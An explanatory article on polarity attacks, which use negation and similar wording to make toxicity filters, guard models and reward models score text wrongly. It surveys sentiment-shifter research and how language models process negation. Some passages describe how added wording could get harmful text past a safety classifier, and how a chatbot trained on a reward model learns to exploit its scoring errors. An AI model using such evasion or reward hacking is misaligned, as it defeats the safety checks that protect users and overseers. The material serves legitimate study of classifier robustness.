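# Polarity evasion attacks against reward models and safety classifiers

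## The systems that score text, and two kinds of polarity error

A polarity attack adds negation, or wording that works much like negation, to a text so that an automatic classifier scores it wrongly. Research on these attacks uses "polarity" in two senses. In grammar, it is the difference between affirming something and denying it ("it rained", "it did not rain"). In work on opinion and feeling, it is the difference between positive and negative ("a lovely film", "a dreadful film"). The two interact, because denying a compliment usually makes an unkind remark and denying an insult usually withdraws it. A program that scores text therefore has to work out what a "not" applies to. If it only registers which words are present, it will give the wrong score when those words are negated.

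Programs that score text now do a lot of work that people used to do. They screen comments on news sites, block chatbot conversations about weapons, grade AI systems' answers and provide the feedback those systems learn from. Toxicity filters and guard models are safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless. LLM judges and reward models measure quality more broadly, including safety.

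### What each system takes in and puts out

A toxicity filter takes a short text, typically an online comment, and returns a score for how abusive it is. The best known is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make someone leave the discussion. It also lists scores for insults, threats, profanity and similar attributes, and suggests using the scores to warn commenters, help moderators or let readers hide comments they don't want to see.

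*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and describes how it works. Perspective scores each text in isolation, with no information about who is speaking to whom, and scores only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw normalised the scores, which run from 0 to 1, against an artificial dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such comments are toxic. Users choose their own cut-off. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and its use extended beyond comment sections. Of the 241 papers, 29 used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and 61 used it to grade or probe the finished models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

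A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) to label another model's prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes input guards, which check the user's prompt before the main model processes it, and output guards, which check the reply, either whole or token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the main model generates it. Qwen3Guard, from the team behind the Qwen language models, is a typical recent example. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input. It outputs a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, a category of harm and, for responses, whether the response is a refusal. The team used it as a live filter and as a source of feedback for training another model.

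An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to rate or compare texts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a well-known judging prompt. It contains a user's question, two answers, and instructions to consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, give a short explanation, and then choose one answer or declare a tie. It also includes an instruction to ignore the answers' length and order, which suggests that both have biased judges. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging (scoring one text), pairwise judging (picking the better of two) and listwise judging (ranking several).

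LLM judges began as a cheap replacement for human graders, and *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) describes their use in evaluating dialogue, summaries, reasoning and code. They are now also used in training, particularly on tasks where no program can check the answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against both pointwise and pairwise judges, and found that training took roughly six times as long with pairwise judges.

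A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a training algorithm adjusts a chatbot so that its answers score higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering data. Developers also generate several answers to one prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, either to show to the user (best-of-N sampling) or to build a new training set (rejection sampling).

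Judges and reward models differ more in how they are built than in what they are for. Malik and colleagues tested both on the same benchmark, which mostly involves picking the one right answer out of four. The best reward model averaged 84.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5%.

### What the training of a reward model rewards

To build a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number. The training data are comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a person (or another model) has looked at two responses and picked one, which gives a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The standard method borrows a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the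 chosen response wins:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. Training then adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two responses score the same, the model gives the chosen one a 50% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the probability is 12% and the loss rises to 2.13. A pair's effect on the training update is proportional to one minus that probability, so pairs in the wrong order have a large effect, and correctly ordered pairs with a wide gap have almost none.

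The loss is low when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

The formula doesn't depend on why people preferred a response. If the chosen responses in a dataset are both polite and correct, raising the score of either polite wording or correct content lowers the loss. Nothing in training favours correct content unless the dataset includes pairs in which politeness and correctness don't go together. Likewise, a reward model learns directly what "not" does only from pairs in which a "not" determines which response is better.

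### How a word comes to stand for a label

Safety classifiers learn in a similar way, though from labels on single texts. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the mismatch between its outputs and the labels people assigned. If most comments containing "idiot" are labeled "toxic", the classifier can remove most of the mismatch on those comments by treating the word as proof of toxicity. The link between word and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but does not determine the right label, since a kind comment can also contain "idiot".

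AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a well-known example from early versions of Perspective. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" got a toxicity score of 32%, while the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman" got 3%. Both versions are equally harmless, so the words naming the speaker must account for the gap. An obvious explanation is that names of minority groups often appear in abusive comments. Outsiders could not confirm this because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw never fully documented the data and the labelling.

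*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that in WildGuardMix, an open dataset commonly used to train guard models, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "harmless". A guard model trained on this data could therefore learn to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety.

Reward models can have the same fault. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, give length as the standard example. People tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to score length. The paper gives two reasons to worry more about reward models than about ordinary classifiers. Human comparisons are expensive, so training sets stay small and accidental patterns are common. Training a chatbot against a reward model also reinforces whatever scores well, so the chatbot can learn to exploit a scoring error regularly even if the error was rare before.

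There is some evidence that single words affect reward scores on their own. Christian and colleagues took ten reward models and scored every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models overrated common words and gave lower scores to references to certain identity groups. Because one-word answers have no grammar, the experiment cannot show how putting "not" before a word changes its score.

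Developers know about the problem, and some train against it. The Qwen team wrote pairs of prompts with the same surface form and opposite labels, such as requests for how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard could not rely on the word "make" to classify them. These pairs address reliance on a verb, but protecting against negation errors would require pairs that differ by a "not".

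### Misses and false alarms

A safety classifier can label harmful text harmless, which is a miss (a false negative), or label harmless text harmful, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Misses expose people to harm, while false alarms silence people who have done nothing wrong or make a chatbot useless for ordinary questions. Attackers may want to cause false alarms too. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make guard models flag safe inputs.

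Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Qwen3Guard lets an operator move it by counting the "controversial" verdict as either unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the test set, as measured by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. The largest version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat prompts, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis prompts. The people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

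A combined score can also hide a large gap between a classifier's two error rates. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reaches an F1 of 97.85% on the WildJailbreak test, but it misses 3.30% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 9.05% of the harmless ones.

This distinction matters here because the subject's terminology blurs it. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) introduced the name "polarity attack" for attempts to get high toxicity scores for inoffensive comments. For example, Perspective still scores a comment as toxic when "not" is added before an insult. These errors are false alarms, and the paper's conclusion links negation to false positives and disguised spelling to false negatives. But "evasion" normally means getting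 harmful text past a detector, which is a miss.

Evidence that a filter raises false alarms on negated text is not evidence that added wording can make it miss harmful text, and in the simplest case it is evidence against it. A filter that ignores "not" raises a false alarm for every negated insult, but for the same reason nobody can get an insult past it by adding "not". Evasion by added wording requires a filter that responds too strongly to the wording, so that a denial or an apology lowers the harm score of text that is still harmful. The two errors therefore need separate measurements. For reward models, which rank answers rather than label them, the counterpart of a miss is a bad answer that scores too high, and the counterpart of a false alarm is a good answer that scores too low.

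### Four kinds of text

A classifier can fail on negation in both directions and still appear to perform well. In an invented example, a classifier scores four remarks, where a put-down counts as harmful, by flagging any text that contains an insult word.

| Text | Kind | Right label | The rule's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | insult, affirmed | harmful | harmful | correct |
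| You are not an idiot | insult, negated | harmless | harmful | false alarm |
| You are clever | praise, affirmed | harmless | harmless | correct |
| You are not clever | praise, negated | harmful | harmless | miss |

The rule gets two of the four kinds of remark right. If each affirmed remark is paired with its negation, the rule gets only one remark right in each pair, because its answer stays the same when "not" is added, even though the correct answer changes.

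Giving "not" a weight of its own cannot fix this in a classifier that simply adds up weights. Suppose the score is $b$, plus $u$ if the text contains an insult word, plus $n$ if it contains "not", and the classifier flags the text if the total is above zero. It must not flag "You are clever", so $b < 0$. It must flag "You are not clever", so $b + n > 0$, which makes $n$ positive. But it must also flag "You are an idiot" and not flag "You are not an idiot", so $b + u > 0$ and $b + u + n < 0$, which makes $n$ negative, and therefore no choice of weights meets all four conditions.

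Early Perspective was also limited because, according to Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, its models used "bag-of-words" features, which record the words in a text but not their order. "You are clever, not an idiot" and "You are an idiot, not clever" contain the same words, so any model that uses only these features must give them the same score. Modern language models use word order and can in principle get all four kinds right. Whether they learn to depends on how much doing so improves their performance on the training data.

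A classifier may gain little from learning to handle negation. Suppose, again for illustration, that a test set has 1,000 remarks, half of them insults and half praise, and that 4% of each are negated. The rule that flags insult words gets all 960 affirmed remarks right and all 40 negated ones wrong, for an accuracy of 96%. It misses 20 of the 500 harmful remarks and raises false alarms on 20 of the 500 harmless ones, so both error rates are 4%, which few people would find alarming. If the training data have the same mix, a classifier that has learned the rule has only 40 remarks in every thousand left to learn from. The same rule scores zero on a test that pairs each affirmed remark with its negation and gives credit only when both are classified correctly.

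## How negation, modal verbs and degree words change sentiment

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of opinion and feeling in text. Researchers in this field had to handle negation long before anyone used language models as safety filters, and the simplest rules for it come from their work. Early programs looked up each word in a dictionary of positive and negative terms and counted which kind was more common. In the 2006 chapter *Contextual Valence Shifters*, Polanyi and Zaenen showed that this method can fail. Their example was a passage from *The Economist* that contains six negative words and only four positive ones, although its writer supports the deregulation it discusses.

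Polanyi and Zaenen proposed that some words change the sentiment scores of the words around them. They called these words valence shifters ("valence" is a word's positive or negative force), and many later authors call them sentiment shifters. In their scheme, an ordinary positive word scores +2 and an ordinary negative word scores −2. "Not" reverses the sign, so "not clever" scores −2. A degree word moves the score by one point, so "deeply suspicious" goes from −2 to −3 and "rather efficient" from +2 to +1. Modal verbs such as "might" and "would", along with "if", set the score to zero because they describe something that may not be the case. In "If Mary were a terrible person, she would be mean to her dogs", both "terrible" and "mean" score zero because the writer isn't claiming that Mary is either.

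Some shifters don't look like negation. "Sufficient" is positive, but "barely sufficient" is negative because "barely" implies that somebody expected more. "Failure to succeed" is negative because of "failure". A program can store a complete list of words like "not" and "never", but words like "fail" and "neglect" are harder to list. In a dissertation, Schulder found that shifters among verbs, nouns and adjectives are far more varied than negation words, and that no resources existed to help identify them. Schulder built a large lexicon of these shifters by combining an automatic classifier with human checking, which reduced the labelling work by more than 70%.

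The scheme also applies beyond single phrases. In "Although Boris is brilliant at math, he is a horrible teacher", "although" cancels "brilliant" and leaves a score of −2. In "John said that Mary was a slob", the insult is John's, and the writer may not agree with it.

### How much accuracy the shifters added

Polanyi and Zaenen worked through their examples by hand, but Kennedy and Inkpen, in *Sentiment Classification of Movie Reviews Using Contextual Valence Shifters*, tested part of the scheme on 2,000 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable. They began by counting positive and negative words from the General Inquirer, a dictionary that tags the senses of English words. They then accounted for negation and degree words, using a parser (a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure) to decide which words each shifter applied to. They also trained a support vector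 machine, a classifier that learns from labelled reviews how much weight to give each word, and added features such as "good, negated" and "good, intensified" to represent the shifters.

| Method | Accuracy without shifters | Accuracy with shifters |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words from the General Inquirer | 61.1% | 62.8% |
| Counting words from the General Inquirer and two further lists | 66.5% | 67.8% |
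| Trained classifier using all but the rarest words | 85.2% | 85.9% |

These gains are statistically significant but small. In the word-counting method, negation accounted for most of the improvement, and degree words added less.

Negation matters more than these results suggest. A film review contains many opinion words, so misreading one "not good" will rarely change the overall verdict. Kennedy and Inkpen suggest that the trained classifier also gained little because it had already picked up some of the effect of negation. If "not" appears more often in unfavourable reviews, the classifier can use it as a sign of a bad review without working out what it negates. A classifier that ignores word order altogether therefore got 85% of the reviews right. Safety filters often have to judge a single sentence, where there may be no other words to make up for a misread "not".

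### Two rules for negation

Polanyi and Zaenen's treatment of "not" is the reversal rule. If a word has score $s$, its negation has the score

$$s' = -s$$

The main alternative is the shift rule, which moves the score a fixed distance $b$ towards the other side of the scale:

$$s' = s - b \cdot \mathrm{sign}(s)$$

*Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) compared two ways of handling negation in a program called SO-CAL, the Semantic Orientation Calculator. SO-CAL's dictionaries hold about 5,000 words, nearly all of which the researchers scored by hand from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive), leaving out neutral words. One rule reverses the sign of a word's score, and the other shifts the score toward the opposite sign by a fixed amount $b$, which the researchers set to 4. "Excellent" scores +5, so reversal gives "not excellent"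 −5, the same score as "atrocious", while the shift rule gives it 5 − 4 = +1. "Terrible" scores −5, so reversal gives "not terrible" +5, the same score as "excellent", while the shift rule gives it −5 + 4 = −1, still slightly negative.

| Word | Score | Negated, by reversal | Negated, by shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| good | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| acceptable | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| sleazy | −3 | +3 | +1 |
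| terrible | −5 | +5 | −1 |

The rules differ in how they rank negated phrases as well as in the scores they assign. Under reversal, denying strong praise is harsher than denying faint praise, so "not excellent" is more negative than "not acceptable". The shift rule gives the opposite order. Taboada and colleagues think the shift rule is closer to how people talk, since someone who calls a film "not excellent" often implies that it was all right, while "not acceptable" is a plain condemnation.

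Degree words cause a further problem for reversal. SO-CAL changes a word's score by a percentage for each degree word: "slightly" takes off 50%, "very" adds 25% and "most" adds 100%. "Good" scores 3, so "very good" scores 3 × 1.25 = 3.75. Reversal then gives "not very good" −3.75, which is harsher than the −3 for "not good". The shift rule makes "not very good" milder, at −0.25 compared with −1 for "not good".

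Taboada and colleagues tested which rule matched people's intuitions by asking workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare negated positive words with negative words. The workers said which was stronger, or that they were equally strong. The shift rule predicted 45.2% of the answers. Reversal predicted 33.4%, about the same as random guessing among three answers. The shift rule's errors partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since any two workers agreed only 51.2% of the time.

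The workers also compared negated negative words with positive ones, with much clearer results. They ranked the negated negative above the positive word only about 5% of the time, which neither rule predicts. Apart from set phrases like "not bad", saying something isn't awful hardly ever counts as praise.

On whole reviews, the choice between the rules made almost no difference. Taboada and colleagues tested SO-CAL on 5,100 reviews of films, cameras and other products. It classified 78.74% correctly with the shift rule and 78.37% with reversal, a difference of 19 reviews. Adding the shift rule to a version with no other refinements raised accuracy from 66.04% to 68.35%. Simply increasing the weight of all negative expressions by half had a larger effect, raising a later version's accuracy from 72.66% to 77.32%, because people tend to use positive language even when they are complaining.

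### Finding what a negation applies to

Both rules can be applied only after the program has identified which words a negation such as "not" affects, called the negation's scope. The scope can begin some distance from the negation. In "Nobody gives a good performance in this movie", "nobody" negates "good" from three words away.

SO-CAL searches backwards from each sentiment word for a negation. Taboada and colleagues tried two stopping rules. Under the first, SO-CAL searches back to the start of the clause, which it recognises by punctuation or by connecting words such as "but". Under the second, more restrictive rule, it continues only as long as each word it passes is on a "skip list", which depends on whether the sentiment word is an adjective, a noun or a verb. For an adjective, the list includes articles, forms of "to be" and a few basic verbs.

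The two searches treat "I don't think it is worth mentioning" differently. Grammatically, "don't" belongs to "think", but the speaker means that it is not worth mentioning. The generous search reaches "don't" and negates "worth". The cautious search passes "is" but stops at "it", because pronouns aren't on the list, and leaves "worth" positive. The cautious search gets this sentence wrong, but it worked better overall, so the researchers used it in all their experiments. The generous search presumably picked up too many negations that belonged to other words.

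SO-CAL handles modal verbs differently because their effect on sentiment varies. Someone who writes "I thought this movie would be as good as the Grinch" is probably about to say that it wasn't, so "good" should count against the film. But in "this movie could be one of the best of the holiday season", the writer means the praise. SO-CAL can't distinguish these cases, so it ignores any sentiment word in the same clause as a modal verb. In "This should have been a great movie", "great" scores 0 instead of +3. The program also ignores sentiment words after "if", after verbs such as "expect" and "doubt", in questions and inside quotation marks. Adding this step raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

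As an exception, SO-CAL keeps a sentiment word's score when a word such as "this" appears close to it, since "this" suggests that the writer is describing something real. For example, a reviewer who asks how an author can get away with "this amateurish crap" is asking a rhetorical question.

Learning negation scope from labelled examples avoids the need to write rules, but people must mark which words each negation covers. Pröllochs, Feuerriegel and Neumann (2017), in *Understanding Negations in Information Processing*, point out that this is expensive and that even experts disagree on the labels. They propose learning scope from reviewers' existing ratings instead. Their program goes through a text word by word and decides whether each word is negated. It then receives a reward based on how well the resulting sentiment matches the rating, and learns by trial and error which decisions earn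 higher rewards. This avoids word-by-word labels, but a single rating gives little information about which decisions were wrong.

### How people rate the phrases

Accuracy on reviews only indirectly tests a rule about phrases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured the sentiment of phrases directly in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*. They used 1,621 common positive and negative words and 1,586 phrases that combine those words with 64 modifiers, such as "never", "might be" and "fairly".

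Rating thousands of phrases consistently on a numerical scale is hard, so the researchers used best–worst scaling. Each person saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score is the proportion of times people picked it as most positive minus the proportion of times they picked it as most negative, so scores range from −1 to 1. Ten people answered each of 6,414 sets of four. When the researchers randomly split the answers in half and scored the terms from each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. They estimated that the smallest difference in score people reliably notice is about 0.07.

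| Kind of modifier | Average change to positive words | Average change to negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Negators ("not", "never", "cannot") | −0.926 | +0.791 |
| Modal verbs ("could", "might be") | −0.317 | +0.238 |
| Degree adverbs ("very", "fairly"), size of change in either direction | 0.201 | 0.166 |

Negators had by far the largest effect, and they changed positive words more than negative ones. "Severe" has a score of −0.833, so an average change from negation would leave it close to zero. The figures for negative words are less certain because they come from 71 negated phrases, compared with 265 for positive words.

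Negators differed considerably in strength. "Will not be" lowered the sentiment of positive words by 1.066 on average, "cannot" by 1.030, "not" by 0.959, "may not" by 0.758 and "never" by 0.650, though some of these averages come from fewer than ten phrases. "Not very" lowered it by 0.961, almost exactly as much as "not". These two averages cover different sets of words, but they support neither reversal, which implies that "not very good" is much harsher than "not good", nor the shift rule, which implies that it is much milder.

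Modal verbs moved words towards neutral, but usually not all the way. "Would have been" had the strongest effect on positive words, at −0.491, which makes sense because it normally describes something that didn't happen. "Might" lowered them by 0.387 and "can" by 0.208. Setting everything under a modal verb to zero, as SO-CAL does, therefore overstates the effect of most modal verbs.

Degree adverbs had small, irregular effects. In more than a third of the phrases, the effect was too small for people to notice. "Certainly" made "important" more positive by 0.21 but made "hope" less positive by 0.31. Only "less" had a large effect, changing the sentiment of positive words by 0.835, much as a negator would.

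Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that neither of the simple rules fits. Strongly positive and strongly negative words move further than mild ones, which contradicts the shift rule's fixed distance. But they don't move as far as reversal requires. And the same negator can do quite different things to words that have similar scores:

| Word | Score | Score after "never" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
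| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −1.098 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.710 |
| better | 0.486 | 0.666 | +0.180 |

"Never good" almost exactly reverses the sentiment of "good". "Never easy" is only slightly negative, perhaps because difficult things can be worthwhile. "Never better" is more positive than "better", since it means that things are as good as they have ever been. No formula that takes only the sentiment score of the word after "never" can produce all three results, so a program has to learn about particular combinations of words.

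### Negation in neural networks

Neural networks can learn combinations like these if the training data contain enough evidence of them. A label for a whole sentence is weak evidence because it doesn't show which part of the sentence a "not" changed. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) broke 11,855 sentences into grammatical phrases and collected sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases in all. A network trained on these data can learn from separate labels for "good film" and "not a good film", which are direct evidence of what the negation did.

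The researchers' own network, the Recursive Neural Tensor Network, builds up a sentence's meaning from its smallest phrases, combining two at a time. It raised accuracy in classifying single sentences as positive or negative from 80% to 85.4%. The researchers also tested negation separately. Because negation affects positive and negative sentences differently, a negated positive sentence had to come out negative, but a negated negative sentence only had to come out less negative. The network did better than the older models on both parts of the test.

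Later networks still had trouble with negation when they learned only from whole sentences. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification*, tested a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary. On a set of film review sentences with two labels, it got 79.3% right overall but only 72.0% of those with a negator. On the Stanford treebank, which has five labels from very negative to very positive, accuracy was 46.5% overall and 39.8% on sentences with negators. The network did better than its overall score on film review sentences with intensifiers such as "very", getting 83.2% right. This suggests that sentence length or complexity may not be the only reason it had trouble with negators.

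Qian and colleagues gave each negator its own learned transformation, a small table of numbers that converts the sentiment predicted for the neighbouring words into the sentiment expected with the negator included. Training penalised the network when its prediction at a negator was far from the transformation's output. They added similar penalties for intensifiers, sentiment words and neutral words. Accuracy on sentences with negators rose from 72.0% to 78.5% on the film review set and from 39.8% to 44.4% on the treebank. Without the negator penalty but with the others, it reached only 74.2% and 41.6%, so most of the improvement came from treating each negator individually. The network learned that "not good" is negative while "not bad" is closer to neutral.

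Only about 15% of the sentences in either dataset contained a negator, which helps explain why the original network had learned so little about negators. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) trained a related kind of network on Yelp reviews and then randomly shuffled the words of the test reviews. Shuffling breaks up phrases like "not bad", but it reduced accuracy by only about 4%, which also suggests that a network may gain little from negation.

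They also worked out how the network handles "not". As the network processes a review, its internal state moves back and forth along a line from unfavourable to favourable. "Great" pushes the state towards the favourable end and "awful" towards the unfavourable end. "Not" pushes it off the line, where positive words have a less positive effect and negative words a less negative one. The state then drifts back to the line over the next five to ten words. The scope of "not" in this network therefore depends partly on distance, and a sentiment word that comes long after its negation may be unaffected.

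Commercial products had similar weaknesses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, which tests one skill at a time with many short sentences made from templates. They tried it on the sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed most of the sentences in which the negation came at the end, as in "I expected the food to be awful, but it wasn't", and most of those in which neutral words separated a negation from the praise it denied. These results describe the services as they were in 2020 and don't show how current language models perform.

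### What carries over to safety scores

Scoring text for harm raises some of the same problems as scoring it for sentiment, although harm and negative sentiment are different. Negation usually weakens a word without producing its opposite, so "You are not an idiot" should score near neutral rather than as positive as "You are an idiot" is negative.

The choice of rule matters most when a text contains both a denied insult and a real one. For example, if "stupid" and "cruel" each score −4 in "You're not stupid, just cruel", the reversal rule scores "not stupid" as +4, so the total is 0 and a filter that adds up the scores would miss the insult. The shift rule, with SO-CAL's constant, scores "not stupid" as 0, so the total is −4. At least one wrapper for a toxicity filter uses the reversal rule.

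If a filter makes the scope of a negation too narrow, it overlooks a denial and raises a false alarm, and if it makes the scope too wide, it treats a real insult as denied and misses it. The cautious search that worked best for reviews would tend to produce false alarms in a safety filter, which is the right choice only if missed insults do more harm than false alarms.

SO-CAL's treatment of modal verbs and quotation marks is a poor model for safety scoring. A program that scores reviews is meant to measure the writer's opinion, so it can reasonably ignore opinions that the writer only imagines or quotes. But a threat containing "might" is still a threat, and dangerous instructions work equally well inside quotation marks. Even for sentiment, "might be" made negative words less negative by only 0.256 on average in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, about a third of the effect of a negator.

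## How language models process negation

The sentiment programs described so far relied on hand-written rules or labelled reviews to handle negation. Developers instead build guard models and reward models on language models that have already been pretrained, which means they have learned to predict words in a vast amount of unlabelled text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in blanks in sentences, while the models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word. Any classifier built on a pretrained model starts with whatever that model learned about "not".

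### Why predicting words teaches little about "not"

A sentence and its denial share nearly all their words, so a model that predicts a word from the words around it has almost the same evidence in both cases. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added negation to 42,867 fill-in-the-blank statements of fact. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the largest group, about 20,000 facts, the larger of two BERT models gave the same top answer with and without negation 45% of the time. A version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89% of the time.

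Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in the training text, but one of their experiments suggests rarity isn't the whole explanation. They trained a new BERT from scratch on an artificial language of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad", with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. Subjects in the same group shared the same properties. For 30% of the subjects, the researchers withheld either the negated or the affirmative sentences, though the model could have worked these out from the rest. It filled in about 90% of the blanks correctly in sentences from its training text, but only about 20% in the withheld ones. Kassner and Schütze think word prediction encourages a model to copy from similar sentences, and the sentence most similar to a negated one is often its affirmative version.

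They then fine-tuned BERT to label whole sentences of this language as true or false. Every false sentence was a true one with a "not" added or removed, so the model could not get the labels right without taking "not" into account. BERT labelled 100% of the unseen sentences correctly. The language was tiny and artificial, but the result shows that a model that predicts words poorly after "not" can still be fine-tuned into a classifier that handles "not" well, provided that the labels depend on it.

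### Labels that seldom depend on negation

In many training sets, the labels hardly depend on negation. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined eight datasets commonly used to train and test language models. In seven of them, between 0.8% and 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in online reviews, conversations and books. They also checked by hand whether removing individual negations would change the right answer. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on each dataset and compared its performance on negations that affected the answer with its performance on those that didn't.

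| Dataset and task | Sentences with negation | Negations that don't affect the answer | RoBERTa's F1 when negation doesn't matter | RoBERTa's F1 when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment of film review sentences | 16.0% | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA: everyday knowledge | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| QQP: whether two questions mean the same | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
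| QNLI: whether a text answers a question | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

An ordinary evaluation would not reveal the problem. On QNLI, RoBERTa scored 0.93 on examples without negation and 0.91 on examples with it, because nearly all the negations in that dataset can be ignored. The 0.67 is a rough figure because it comes from only about 20 examples. The SST-2 and CommonsenseQA results are based on about 100 examples each and are in the same direction.

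### When "not" predicts the label

Training data can also teach a model to give negation too much weight. The best-documented case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction), or impossible to tell (neutral). To build the large datasets for this task, researchers showed premises to crowd workers and asked them to write a hypothesis of each kind.

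An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not". Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one crowd worker wrote the contradiction that the woman is not taking money for them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, which should have made the task impossible. It got 67% right on the SNLI dataset and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

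Models that saw both sentences apparently used the same clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested got 93.4% right on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had classified correctly, and 72.7% on the others. Negation accounts for only part of this gap, since sentence length and vague words also predicted the labels, and no single word was very common. Cleaning the data is also difficult, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels.

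In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested whether an irrelevant negation would mislead models of that period. They added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in a MultiNLI test set, which doesn't change the correct label. Average accuracy across six models fell from 70.5% to 47.2%.

Naik and colleagues found that the additional errors were wrong "neutral" answers, which they attribute to the extra words making the two sentences less alike. Wrong "contradiction" answers did not increase, as they would have if the word "not" had misled the models into giving that answer. In another of their tests, adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered average accuracy to 53.3%. This supports their explanation, since unrelated words alone can account for most of the loss.

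The same study shows how much these models relied on shared words. When the researchers changed one word of a sentence to its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", the models got between 6% and 36% right on one of two test sets. Most of their wrong answers were "entailment", presumably because the sentences were otherwise identical. These models are long out of date, but the results show that lower accuracy after someone adds a "not" doesn't establish that the "not" caused it.

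### "A robin is not a bird"

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, avoided the problem of extra words by borrowing very short sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment. Ettinger used 18 nouns and nine categories to build 72 items, such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", each completed with "bird" or "tree". BERT passed if it gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. It did so for 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones, so it rated "A robin is not a bird" as more likely than "A robin is not a tree".

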